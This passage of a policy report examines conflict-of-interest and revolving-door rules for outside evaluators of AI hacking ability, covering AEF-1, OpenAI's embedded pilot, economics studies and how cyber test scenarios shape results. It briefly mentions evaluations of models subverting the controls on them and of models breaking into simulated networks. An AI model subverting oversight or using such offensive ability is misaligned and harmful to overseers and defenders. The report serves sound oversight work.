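But the wording covers only the conflicts of staff. The cyber command's contract belongs to the firm, so an employee who reads the wording literally could leave it out. METR's staff also have to imagine how a reasonable outsider would see them, and people often misjudge how they look to strangers. A funder can easily fix this by showing the written description to several people with no connection to the evaluator and asking how it looks to them. The group should include both people who are comfortable with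 defense work and people who aren't, so that its makeup doesn't decide the answer.

SecureBio's rule on control is stricter than AEF-1's. It does not allow "any AI developers" to control its work, which rules out control by rivals of the company under test as well as by the company itself. It also discloses other potential conflicts relevant to an assessment. Developers see its reports before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they have no authority to hide unfavorable results. SecureBio indicates whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

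Two of SecureBio's practices would need care in cybersecurity. SecureBio withholds information that could help someone cause harm, and it may consult academia, civil society and governments about what to withhold. An exploit evaluator that did the same would have to make sure that any government body it consulted was not also its customer. SecureBio also keeps a set of test tasks that it shares with no external entity. That rule would keep the tasks from a military customer as well as from a developer, but it would not protect the findings, which might interest the customer more.

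### The Forum's letter on embedded evaluators

In September 2026, several developers called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. The AI Evaluator Forum responded with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets out five conditions. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and a former chief AI officer of the NSA.

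The condition on independence is stricter than AEF-1's control clause. Frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, even one that evaluates another developer. The evaluator should not have "other significant commercial business with them" or accept any reward that depends on its findings. On a plain reading, Accenture does not meet the condition for its work at Anthropic, because the two companies have a joint business group and a joint security product.

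This minimum also omits the military customer. The letter's more general duty to "disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest" would cover the cyber command's contract and, unlike AEF-1's disclosure clause, would require the evaluator to mitigate the conflict as well as disclose it. But the letter does not define what counts as mitigation.

The omission is more serious because, under another condition, embedded evaluators should get the same level of access as a developer's highly privileged employees. That is a clear gain when the evaluator has no outside customers, but the hypothetical firm would see unreleased models, and perhaps the flaws those models had found, while selling exploits to a buyer who could obviously use both.

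The letter also calls for several evaluators with different expertise and viewpoints, and for openness about where their conclusions differ. This could help expose a skewed result, provided the evaluators have different customers. If three firms all depend on the same defense ministry, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears.

Under the first of the two remaining conditions, a developer could request redactions only for a limited time and only to protect things such as intellectual property, customers' information, privacy and security. The second would protect evaluators from retaliatory lawsuits and continue their funding after an unflattering report. The letter has no equivalent protection for an evaluator whose findings annoy some other customer, which is the risk the invented firm would face.

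### OpenAI's embedded pilot

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The pilot concerns alignment (whether models behave as intended) and safeguards, not hacking ability, but a capability evaluator working inside a developer may well get similar terms.

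The four assignments differ a lot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months at OpenAI to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plans for the others. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and will set its own priorities within an agreed scope. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and he seems to be right. Helping a developer's researchers debug their training is useful, but a funder should not count it as independent evaluation.

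*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's planned six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. OpenAI does not pay Transluce or its staff, but it covers computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace.

#### Conflicts and cooling-off periods

OpenAI's protocols for the pilot cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Under Transluce's terms, embedded staff also need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A developer has good reason to check who enters its offices, but it probably worries most about ties to its rivals, since those put its secrets at risk. It might or might not reject a tester with a current military contract, and the public might not find out which it did.

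Similarly, a cooling-off period that covers only moves between the evaluator and OpenAI doesn't restrict a tester who leaves the pilot for a company that sells exploits. A funder using such a rule should specify which employers it covers and how long it lasts.

#### Redaction and attestation

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". These grounds are broader than the list in the Forum's letter, since most of what an embedded evaluator sees is nonpublic. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can disclose whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and the complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

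The ban on publishing about internal models would be a serious problem for a capability test. The evaluator could not tell the public about a dangerous ability until OpenAI released a model that had it. The result would be worse with the hypothetical firm, because its testers would know about the ability while defenders did not.

Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish something an evaluator learns in conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally states that it is true or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to make that statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

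The attestation rule protects OpenAI from having an employee's guess published as fact, but it also lets the company veto testimony that Apollo cannot confirm elsewhere. The right to report a refusal makes the arrangement tolerable, and a funder that accepts an attestation rule should insist on that right.

#### Disputes over access

Critics have focused on the evaluators' limited access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who pointed out that none of the four evaluators has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other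 employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

In early December, Apollo's head of research complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. According to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026), Nightingale's researchers warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. The terms allowed two very different readings of the scope, and OpenAI controls Apollo's access while they dispute it.

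### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Joe Bak-Coleman's two posts are the most detailed attack on the Forum's claim to independence. In the first, published on 28 November 2026, he argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. People involved in the Forum's work responded by pointing him to AEF-1, which he criticized in the second post, on 3 December.

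Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1's 39 references are almost all about AI, and that the standard omits decades of work on conflicts of interest in fields such as medicine. He illustrates the problem with a hypothetical brother and sister who start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and founds an evaluator with funding from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity to replace what he gave up. Bak-Coleman says no specific prompt in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts. The general disclosure clause ought to catch all of them, so the disagreement is about how much to rely on a general clause.

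#### Recent jobs and pending offers

AEF-1's employment prompt covers only simultaneous work. Someone who left the developer last month, or who hopes to join it next month, can answer no. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the scientific journal PNAS, which counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

He gives three real examples:

- One member of METR's team assessing Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was no.
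- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI, and whom OpenAI lists as a contributor to GPT-4o's safety report, later coauthored a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- A researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI, but the earlier job does not appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist.

The first example is less damaging to METR than it sounds, because Bak-Coleman's link for it leads to the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR seems to have told readers about the talks. The example is good evidence against the checklist, since the accurate answer to the question was no and a reader who looked only at that answer would have learned nothing about the talks. None of the three examples shows that a job or an offer changed a finding, but a disclosure rule is meant to apply before anyone can know whether that happened.

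The same gap exists for the offensive cyber market. An evaluator's lead tester might have recently left an exploit broker or be negotiating to join one. AEF-1's prompt would not cover either case, or a current job at a broker.

#### Competitors' stakes

AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's stake but doesn't expressly bar the competitor from controlling the evaluator. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025 and that Goodfire is now an embedded assessor at OpenAI. He adds that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, and that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

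Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If both accounts are right, Goodfire has had a competitor of OpenAI as an investor and OpenAI as a possible buyer. Refusing a large offer is some evidence that the company values its independence. But an offer to buy a firm is at least as relevant as an offer to hire one tester, and asking about simultaneous employment would not reveal it.

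For comparison, Bak-Coleman cites the conflict rules of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology. Under those rules, a panelist's tie to a company matters even if the company only sells a treatment that competes with one the guideline covers. The panelist may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

#### Family, future access and donors

Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 is too lenient about relatives, friends and colleagues. His example of a brother and sister shows why that matters, since shares can move out of an evaluator's name but stay in the family. In the offensive cyber market, the equivalent question would be whether an evaluator's close relative works for an exploit seller or an agency that buys from one.

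He also argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with future access, which a developer can offer or withhold without paying anyone. In OpenAI's pilot, for example, Transluce intends to follow its six weeks with a broader assessment in early 2027, but the two sides have not finalized the details, and OpenAI decides on requests for more access in the meantime. Transluce's partial answer is to publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Apollo's public complaint is some evidence that an evaluator can criticize a developer while depending on it for access, though we can't infer from one case how many evaluators keep quiet.

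His last objection is that donors to evaluators can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He expects people to reply that some donors have moved their holdings into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that public trust depends on the whole structure rather than on individuals' intentions. This is a fair point about perceived conflicts, but it is weaker evidence of actual influence, because a donor who funds a charity that funds an evaluator has much less power over the evaluator's findings than a customer who supplies most of its income.

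Bak-Coleman's examples all concern ties to AI companies, so even this critic of AEF-1 largely shares its view of where the danger comes from.

### What lawmakers might require

AEF-1 and the Forum's letter are binding only if a contract or law adopts them. Lawmakers have begun to consider their own rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) summarizes US proposals in state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. A funder working in the United States should check the current wording of California's SB 813 and AB 1405, Illinois's SB 315 and Connecticut's HB 5222, because bills can change a lot between drafts.

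The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives outside evaluators a role in testing the most capable models. The European Commission's AI Office held a workshop on the qualifications and independence these evaluators should have, and the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the workshop's report.

In any of these texts, the most important detail is whom the evaluator must be independent from. If a rule names only the developer, the invented firm passes. If it requires independence from the AI industry, the firm probably still passes, because a military cyber command that buys exploits is not an AI company in the ordinary sense. If it requires freedom from any interest that could affect the evaluator's judgment, the firm would have trouble passing. A funder should also check who decides whether the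 evaluator meets the requirement, because a broad definition achieves little if the evaluator applies it to itself. Unless a law forbids it, a funder can ask for more than the legal minimum.

### Testing the rules on the invented evaluator

The table applies each rule to the firm that earns 60% of its revenue from a military cyber command. It includes the cardiology rule for comparison.

| Rule | Whose ties count | Does it catch the firm? |
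|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, control | The developer | No |
| AEF-1, competitor's stake | The developer's competitors | No |
| AEF-1, simultaneous employment | The developer and its direct competitors | No |
| AEF-1, general disclosure | Anyone, if relevant to the evaluation | Yes, if the firm considers the contract relevant; disclosure only |
| SecureBio, control | Any AI developer | No |
| SecureBio, payment for an assessment | Whoever funds the assessment | No, because the military contract is separate |
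| SecureBio, general disclosure | Anyone, if relevant to the assessment | Yes, if the firm considers the contract relevant; disclosure only |
| METR, reasonable person | Anyone with a tie to staff on the assessment | Probably, if the firm's revenue counts as a conflict of its staff |
| AI Evaluator Forum letter, minimum terms | Frontier AI companies | No |
| AI Evaluator Forum letter, general duty | Anyone | Yes, and the firm must mitigate the conflict |
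| OpenAI's screening of Transluce staff | Whoever OpenAI considers relevant | Possibly, at OpenAI's discretion |
| Cardiology guideline rule | Makers of competing products | Yes, by analogy; no vote on the findings |

The firm passes every rule that names a specific tie to an AI company. It can fail only the general rules, which depend on someone, usually an employee of the firm, deciding that a military contract is relevant.

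The narrow rules have a reasonable defense. The developer has the largest stake in most evaluations, controls access to the model, and often has a say in what the evaluator publishes. No military customer has that combination of powers. A form covering every customer would also be long, and most of the answers would be irrelevant. I think most funders could safely ignore an evaluator's defense contracts when the evaluation tests whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice.

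Cyber evaluations are different because the customer may want the ability that the test measures. The cardiology rule is helpful here because an AI model that writes exploits competes with human-written exploits, which puts a firm that sells exploits in much the same position as a drug company whose rival's product is under review. In cardiology, that company would not be considered independent just because it had no ties to the rival.

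General disclosure clauses also work only if the evaluator is free to disclose. The cyber command might forbid the firm to name it, or even to acknowledge the contract. The firm could then write that it has "government clients", which would be true but almost useless. A funder should ask for the type of buyer, the kind of product and the share of revenue, since the firm may be able to give these without naming anyone. If it can't, the funder should grade the tie as if the answers were unfavorable.

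A funder can repair AEF-1 fairly simply by keeping its clauses but extending them beyond the developer and its competitors to any organization that supplies more than 5% of the evaluator's revenue or would gain or lose from the result. The questions should cover current work, pending contracts and the past 48 months, and the funder should decide which answers matter. The cardiology rule then suggests a workable outcome for the invented firm, in which its testers could contribute their knowledge of exploits but someone else would decide whether the model had crossed a threshold.

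## Hiring from and losing staff to the offensive and defense industries

Asking evaluators about the past 48 months will turn up many job moves, because most people who can judge a model's exploits learned to write exploits elsewhere. The funder then has to decide which moves matter. Direct evidence on AI evaluators is lacking, but economists have studied the same concern among patent examiners, credit analysts and financial regulators. They call the movement of staff between an overseer and the companies it oversees the revolving door, and their results are mixed.

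### How a job move can bias a tester

People may stay loyal to a former employer, especially if they still have friends or shares there, but the evidence for this is thin. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) compared lawyers whom the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had recruited from private law firms with their colleagues. In a sample of 195 pairings of a lawyer with a case, it found no systematic difference in their results. But it tested whether the recruits were lenient in general, whereas a funder would want to know whether an evaluator's staff are lenient towards their former employers.

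Former colleagues can also do favors for the person who left. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a study of companies answering SEC questions about their filings. Companies that used former SEC lawyers had about 32% lower odds of amending the filing afterwards. The result came mainly from lawyers who had left the SEC recently, which fits the study's explanation that they still knew people there. An AI safety institute could have the same problem if one of its testers joins an evaluator whose work the remaining staff review.

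The hope of a future job can influence a tester even without an offer or a deal. Not wanting to annoy a company they might apply to next year may be enough.

Shared assumptions are harder to spot because they can bias people who have no personal motive. A ProMarket article describes a possible case of "cultural capture" at the SEC. None of the enforcement attorneys the article identified as working there in 2015 left for traditional work representing shareholders who sue companies, and only five of those working there in 2019 had done such work before. An evaluator staffed entirely by former military hackers might have a similar blind spot about which attacks count as serious. Hiring a few people who have spent their careers defending ordinary companies against cyberattacks might fix this, but disclosure won't, because every team member would disclose the same background.

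Secrecy duties can distort a report even when the tester is trying to be fair. A former intelligence officer may know that a model's attack technique works in practice but be unable to say how they know. They could leave the point out or state it without giving reasons. Some former officers must also submit their writing to their old agency before publication, which gives the agency a chance to delay or cut a finding.

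### What the Pentagon figures can and can't show

In *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021), GAO matched Pentagon personnel files with tax records for 14 large contractors. It found that in 2019 these companies employed 1,718 former senior or acquisition officials who had left the Defense Department since 2014. About 94% were acquisition officials, who manage purchasing. Most of the 1,718 worked for companies that develop weapons, and Raytheon Technologies employed the most, with 315.

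The 1,718 former officials working for the contractors were only about 1.7% of the 100,660 such officials who left in those years, and about 0.11% of the contractors' workforces. But 102 of them had been generals, admirals or senior civilians, and a contractor may need only one well-placed former official to gain an advantage.

GAO counted jobs and did not examine anyone's decisions, so none of this is evidence of bias. The count of 1,718 is also a poor measure of hiring in the offensive cyber market. It doesn't separate out intelligence staff, and it excludes military hackers who were neither senior nor in purchasing, as well as anyone who joined a small exploit firm.

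The most useful finding for a funder may be how poorly the contractors tracked the former officials they employed. The ten that gave GAO personnel data reported a total of 816, while GAO's own matching found 1,149 at the same companies. GAO could not reconcile the lists because of limits on the use of tax data. Several contractors said their personnel systems weren't built to find such people. A funder should therefore question each tester directly instead of relying on the evaluator's human resources department.

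The number of known violations is also limited evidence of how often they occur. GAO mentions only a handful of reported violations by former Pentagon staff over a decade, but the department's inspector general told GAO that it does not track how many violations are alleged or confirmed.

### Favors for future employers

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) provides the strongest evidence that people favor a future employer. The study linked more than a million US patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical unit, so an examiner could not pick out the strong applications from a favorite firm. Tabakovic and Wollmann could also compare how the same examiner treated different firms.

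Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, a difference of roughly 8 to 12 percentage points. The obvious objection is that examiners might have joined these firms because the firms did good work. Tabakovic and Wollmann have several answers to this:

- Patents that examiners granted to their future employers went on to receive 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were weaker.
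- The favoritism averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong private-sector job growth and 7.4 points in weak years.
- Examiners who later left for law firms were more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern.

The examiners also favored firms that never hired them. Grant rates were 6.2% to 11% higher for other firms in the same ZIP code as the eventual employer. This is a problem for any rule that takes effect at a job offer, because the examiners seem to have been trying to please a group of possible employers.

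Credit analysts show a narrower version of the same behavior. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated, and measured how far the analysts' ratings diverged from other agencies' ratings before the move. The analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers, but there was no evidence that they did so for the other companies they covered. Tabakovic and Wollmann call the effect modest, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

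The timing is similar in other professions. *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts* (Lourie, 2019) found that stock analysts issued biased forecasts, price targets and recommendations in the year before a company they covered hired them. *A Regulator's Career Option* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) cites an older finding that members of the US Federal Communications Commission who later took industry jobs increased their support for industry by nearly 11% in their last year in office.

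### Evidence that the revolving door improves work

*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 of their ratings from 2000 to 2009. Kempf measured accuracy mainly by how much a separate Moody's team later corrected each rating. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate were 78% (5.5 percentage points) more likely to move to a prestigious investment bank.

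That could just mean that banks hire good people. To test whether the prospect of a bank job made analysts work harder, Kempf used two outside influences on an analyst's chances of getting one: swings in banks' demand for staff, and the departures of colleagues who had started in the same year but rated different products. She estimates that a one-standard-deviation rise in the chance of a bank job made ratings 38% to 44% more accurate.

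But Kempf also found favoritism: optimism about one bank's deals raised an analyst's chance of a job at that bank, though optimistic ratings did not improve the overall chance of a job. ProMarket's *Revolving Doors in the Private Sector* reports that in an earlier draft she acknowledged bias towards future employers in an analyst's final year, and argued that analysts rarely rate a future employer just before they move.

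The SEC study by deHaan and colleagues covers 336 trial lawyers and 284 accounting cases between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. Those who went to firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been tougher prosecutors than their colleagues. Lawyers who joined a firm in the top quarter for such work had won 28% higher damages than those who joined a typical firm, and were more likely to have charged the chief executive.

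Less reassuringly, deHaan and colleagues also found that defendants whose law firms employed more former SEC lawyers paid lower damages. Lawyers in their last year at the SEC were less likely to charge the chief executive, although that difference disappeared when the researchers compared the same lawyers' earlier and later cases. Only 15 lawyers had cases in both periods, so this comparison could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers also could not observe investigations that the SEC dropped without charging anyone, where a favor would be easiest to hide. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on departing SEC enforcement staff inconclusive, and that seems right.

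The two groups of studies conflict less than they appear to. Kempf's analysts were better than their peers overall but generous to a particular bank. Tabakovic and Wollmann found a similar pattern among patent examiners. Patents from examiners who later left drew 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents, except when the applicant was a future or likely employer. A good overall record is therefore poor evidence that someone was impartial toward the company that hired them.

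### When employers reward leniency and when they reward skill

Leniency helps a reviewer get hired when the future employer gains from the decision itself, can tell who made it, and can expect that nobody else will check it closely. Patent examination meets all three conditions. Each grant helps law firms justify their fees, the examiner's name is on the cover sheet, and Tabakovic and Wollmann describe supervisors' approval as mostly a rubber stamp.

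Skill helps a person get hired when the employer wants them for future work and can see how good they are. A law firm that defends clients against the SEC benefits from hiring someone who knows how the SEC wins cases. No SEC lawyer in the sample joined a firm he had litigated against, so the lawyers' toughness had not hurt the firms that hired them. Bankers could tell which Moody's analysts were accurate because they could see the ratings and their corrections.

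An exploit seller probably hires mostly for skill, and would be impressed by a tester who got a model to break into a fully protected browser. A tester who wants to work there would therefore have a reason to put more effort into elicitation, meaning getting the model to show its full ability. This is mostly good for the evaluation, since a model looks safer than it is when testers make too little effort. But it could also tempt a tester to present a partial success as a complete one.

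The seller might also care about the evaluation's result, and could want the model either restricted or left unrestricted. A funder usually can't tell which, but it can ask whether the seller would gain or lose from a particular finding and, if so, treat the evaluator's job there as a conflict of interest.

The developer under test has a more obvious interest, because it wants to hire skilled attackers for its security team and also benefits from a mild finding about its model. A tester who hopes to work there is in much the same position as an analyst rating the deals of a bank they hope to join.

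### How much carries over to AI evaluators

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that the revolving door's effects differ between agencies, so the patent office's percentages are not a reliable guide to an evaluator's.

The patent study has the best design, and its basic finding probably applies to evaluators, but the size of the effect may not. Patent examiners decide alone, while evaluators usually work in teams, where a colleague may notice a strange judgment. The result is most relevant where one person decides whether a model's scores mean it has crossed a threshold. The findings of Cornaggia and colleagues apply most directly to testers who join the developer they have just assessed. They apply less well to testers who join exploit sellers, because evaluators don't usually test those sellers' products.

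Kempf's encouraging result depends on someone later finding out who was right. Evaluators rarely get this feedback, because safeguards or a decision to withhold the model may prevent the attacks they predicted. An evaluator can't expect the job market to reward accuracy unless the funder pays someone to repeat part of the evaluation.

The SEC results apply least well to AI evaluators. A trial lawyer faces a judge and opposing lawyers, and much of the record is public, while an evaluator may have none of these. An evaluator's equivalent of dropping an investigation is not running a test.

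Classified careers make this harder to study. Tabakovic and Wollmann could trace examiners through a public list of patent practitioners, but no such list exists for people who join intelligence agencies. Firms like Irregular are also so small that, even with complete career records, a researcher could not detect a bias of a tenth of a standard deviation. Funders will therefore have to decide whether to adopt a rule without proof of bias.

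A small field may also increase the temptation to favor possible employers. Patent examiners were lenient toward a group of firms that might hire them. Someone who tests models for exploit-writing ability could probably name most of their own possible employers, and may know the people who run them.

### Rules a funder could copy

US rules for former officials mostly restrict contact with the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments* explains that they focus on former employees who try to influence their former colleagues in government on someone else's behalf. GAO points out that the criminal restrictions still let a former official help a contractor behind the scenes, as long as they don't share nonpublic information. An evaluator's conflicts of interest would arise in this kind of behind-the-scenes work.

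Under the UK's business appointment rules, departing civil servants must apply for permission before taking certain outside jobs, generally for up to two years after leaving. Approval may come with conditions such as a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. In October 2025, the government closed the advisory committee that handled the most senior cases and divided its work between the Civil Service Commission and the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards.

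| Rule | What it restricts | How long | Value to a funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| US recusal while job hunting | Official work that could affect a possible employer's finances | During the search and after accepting a job | High; it applies before an offer |
| US pay ban | Pay from a contractor after certain roles or decisions involving more than $10 million | 1 year | High for people who decide findings |
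| US ban on switching sides | Representing others to the government on a specific matter from the old job | Life if personally involved; 2 years if only responsible for it | Useful if it also covers work behind the scenes |
| US senior officials' cooling-off period | Representing an employer to the official's old agency | 1 year | Useful for institute staff who join evaluators |
| US ethics letter | Pay from a defense contractor before getting written advice, for certain officials | 2 years | High; it settles doubts before work starts |
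| US lobbying limits | Lobbying on defense matters by generals, admirals and equivalent civilians | 1 or 2 years, by rank | Low |
| US limit on former intelligence staff | National security work for foreign governments, for people who held certain posts | 30 months | Worth asking about; doesn't cover ordinary domestic employers |
| UK business appointment rules | Certain outside jobs taken without permission | Generally up to 2 years | High; conditions can fit the case |

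The US pay ban lets a former official work for a division or affiliate of the contractor that makes a different product. A funder adopting a similar ban should leave out this exception, since GAO treats affiliates as one firm when it judges a contractor's objectivity.

Rules that depend on salary also carry a risk, because people can keep their pay below the threshold. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) analyzed payroll data on 22 million federal employees and found salaries bunched just below the level that triggers post-employment limits. According to Charles-Cadogan, a later version of the study estimates that 49% of regulators in the agencies most exposed to the revolving door respond to this incentive, giving up 7.4% of their potential wages to avoid the limits. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found the same behavior in Congress after a 2007 law restricted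 lobbying by staff who earned at least 75% of a member's salary. A funder should base its rule on what a person does in the evaluation, because evaluators can adjust titles and salaries much more easily than duties.

The Pall Mall Process is less useful for this purpose, because its code for states can't bind a private evaluator's recruits. A funder also learns little about a tester from knowing that their former employer sold to a government that signed the code. If the process produces firm standards for companies, a funder could reasonably ask whether a recruit's last employer met them.

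### A workable hiring rule

The rule below applies to people who design a test, run it or sign its findings. An "interested organization" is the developer whose model is being tested, one of its competitors, or any buyer or seller in the offensive cyber market that would gain or lose from the result.

1. Each person lists their employers and paying clients for the past five years. If secrecy prevents them from naming one, they describe the type of organization and give dates. If they can't do even that, the funder treats the tie as current.
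2. For two years after leaving an interested organization, a person may help with the test but may not decide what the results mean. This recusal continues for as long as they have shares, deferred pay, a right to return, or a secrecy duty that would stop them reporting a finding. Nobody ever judges their own earlier work.
3. A person who discusses a job with an interested organization tells the funder within two working days, whoever started the conversation, and stops work on the test until the funder has decided what they may do.
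4. If a person leaves for an interested organization, someone without such a tie rechecks the judgments they made in their last 12 months.
5. Anyone who decided the findings waits a year before joining the developer they assessed or an offensive buyer or seller with a direct interest in the result.

The five-year list covers the same period as the grading table for ties, which is a year longer than the PNAS window. The two-year recusal is a judgment, because the SEC comment-letter study suggests that recent departures matter most but doesn't give a cut-off. The 12-month recheck has better support, since the stock analysts in Lourie's study and the communications commissioners both showed bias in their final year.

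Suppose a tester left an exploit broker eight months ago and now works on a browser test. She can write attack code and explain why an attempt failed, but a colleague decides whether the model has reached the threshold. Halfway through the test, a rival broker invites her to lunch to discuss a job. She tells the funder and stops work. If she turns the job down, the funder can let her return on the original terms. If she takes it, someone else reviews her judgments, even if nobody suspects wrongdoing.

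Requiring people to report early job talks addresses a real problem. GAO describes a Pentagon product manager who sought a job at Amazon while working on a major cloud-computing contract. The inspector general found that the official failed to disclose the negotiations and made false statements about them. Seven of the eight weapons developers that GAO surveyed require a recusal letter before they will consider a current Defense Department employee, so such a demand is not unusual. OpenAI's pilot has its own cooling-off terms, but a funder needs terms that also cover the offensive cyber market.

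Staff on loan from an intelligence agency need stricter treatment than former agency staff because they haven't left, and their next promotion may depend on the agency. An AI safety institute should treat them as current employees of the agency, using their knowledge but leaving the findings to someone else.

The one-year wait in the last item is the part most likely to do harm. Kempf warns that a broad ban would give analysts less reason to do good work, and she prefers restricting only moves to companies they have recently rated. Tabakovic and Wollmann also decline to recommend cooling-off periods based on their evidence, because such limits may deter talented people from joining. However, Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* reports an estimate from Kalmenovitz and his coauthors that tighter federal limits would reduce the supply of public-sector workers by only 0.14%. That figure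 covers the whole federal workforce, and browser-exploit specialists have far better alternatives than the average civil servant. The wait therefore applies only to the few people who decide findings.

A waiting period may also be impossible to enforce. California, where many of the leading developers are based, voids most agreements that stop people from taking a new job. Where the law rules out a waiting period, the funder can still use the early notice and the recheck, which don't stop anyone from leaving.

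## Choosing the test scenarios

The hiring rule above lets someone who recently left an exploit broker help design a test, as long as they don't interpret the results. They still have a lot of influence, because the design can determine the result before anyone interprets it. A scenario is the task, target, tools and assumed attacker that make up one test. If an evaluator with an outside interest chooses the scenario, GAO's category of biased ground rules applies.

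### Six choices in a cyber scenario

Designers set the attacker's skill and knowledge partly through the help they give the model. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on 110 flaws in real web applications and on eight simulated company networks. The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, solved 16.1% of the web tasks when given only the application's address and 33.0% when given more concrete hints. Hints raised its score on the network tasks from 31.7% to 46.3%. An evaluator can therefore double the same system's score on the same flaws by assuming a better-informed attacker.

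The choice of target can make the same model look harmless or dangerous. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. That result alone could suggest that Sol poses little risk to companies, even though GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had already taken over The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as AISI reported in May.

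The tools a model is given matter about as much. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranks 18 models by their hacking ability. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that the firm tested them without a tool menu or supporting software, and that the ranking no longer held when a model had better equipment. Booz Allen warns that testing models in isolation understates the risk. Sperisen and colleagues found something similar with human attackers. People with some security background struggled with the harder capture-the-flag challenges even with eight hours and a chatbot from August 2025, but anyone who can install a coding agent can now solve them.

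The defenses in a scenario may depend on what the designers could get to work. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team and no human or AI response to an attack. AISI also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it didn't work well with the range's nested virtual machines. The models' goal was to recover an administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password), so leaving Credential Guard on might have affected the result.

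A time limit can reverse a test's result. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6, so a 24-hour limit would have turned at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes into failures.

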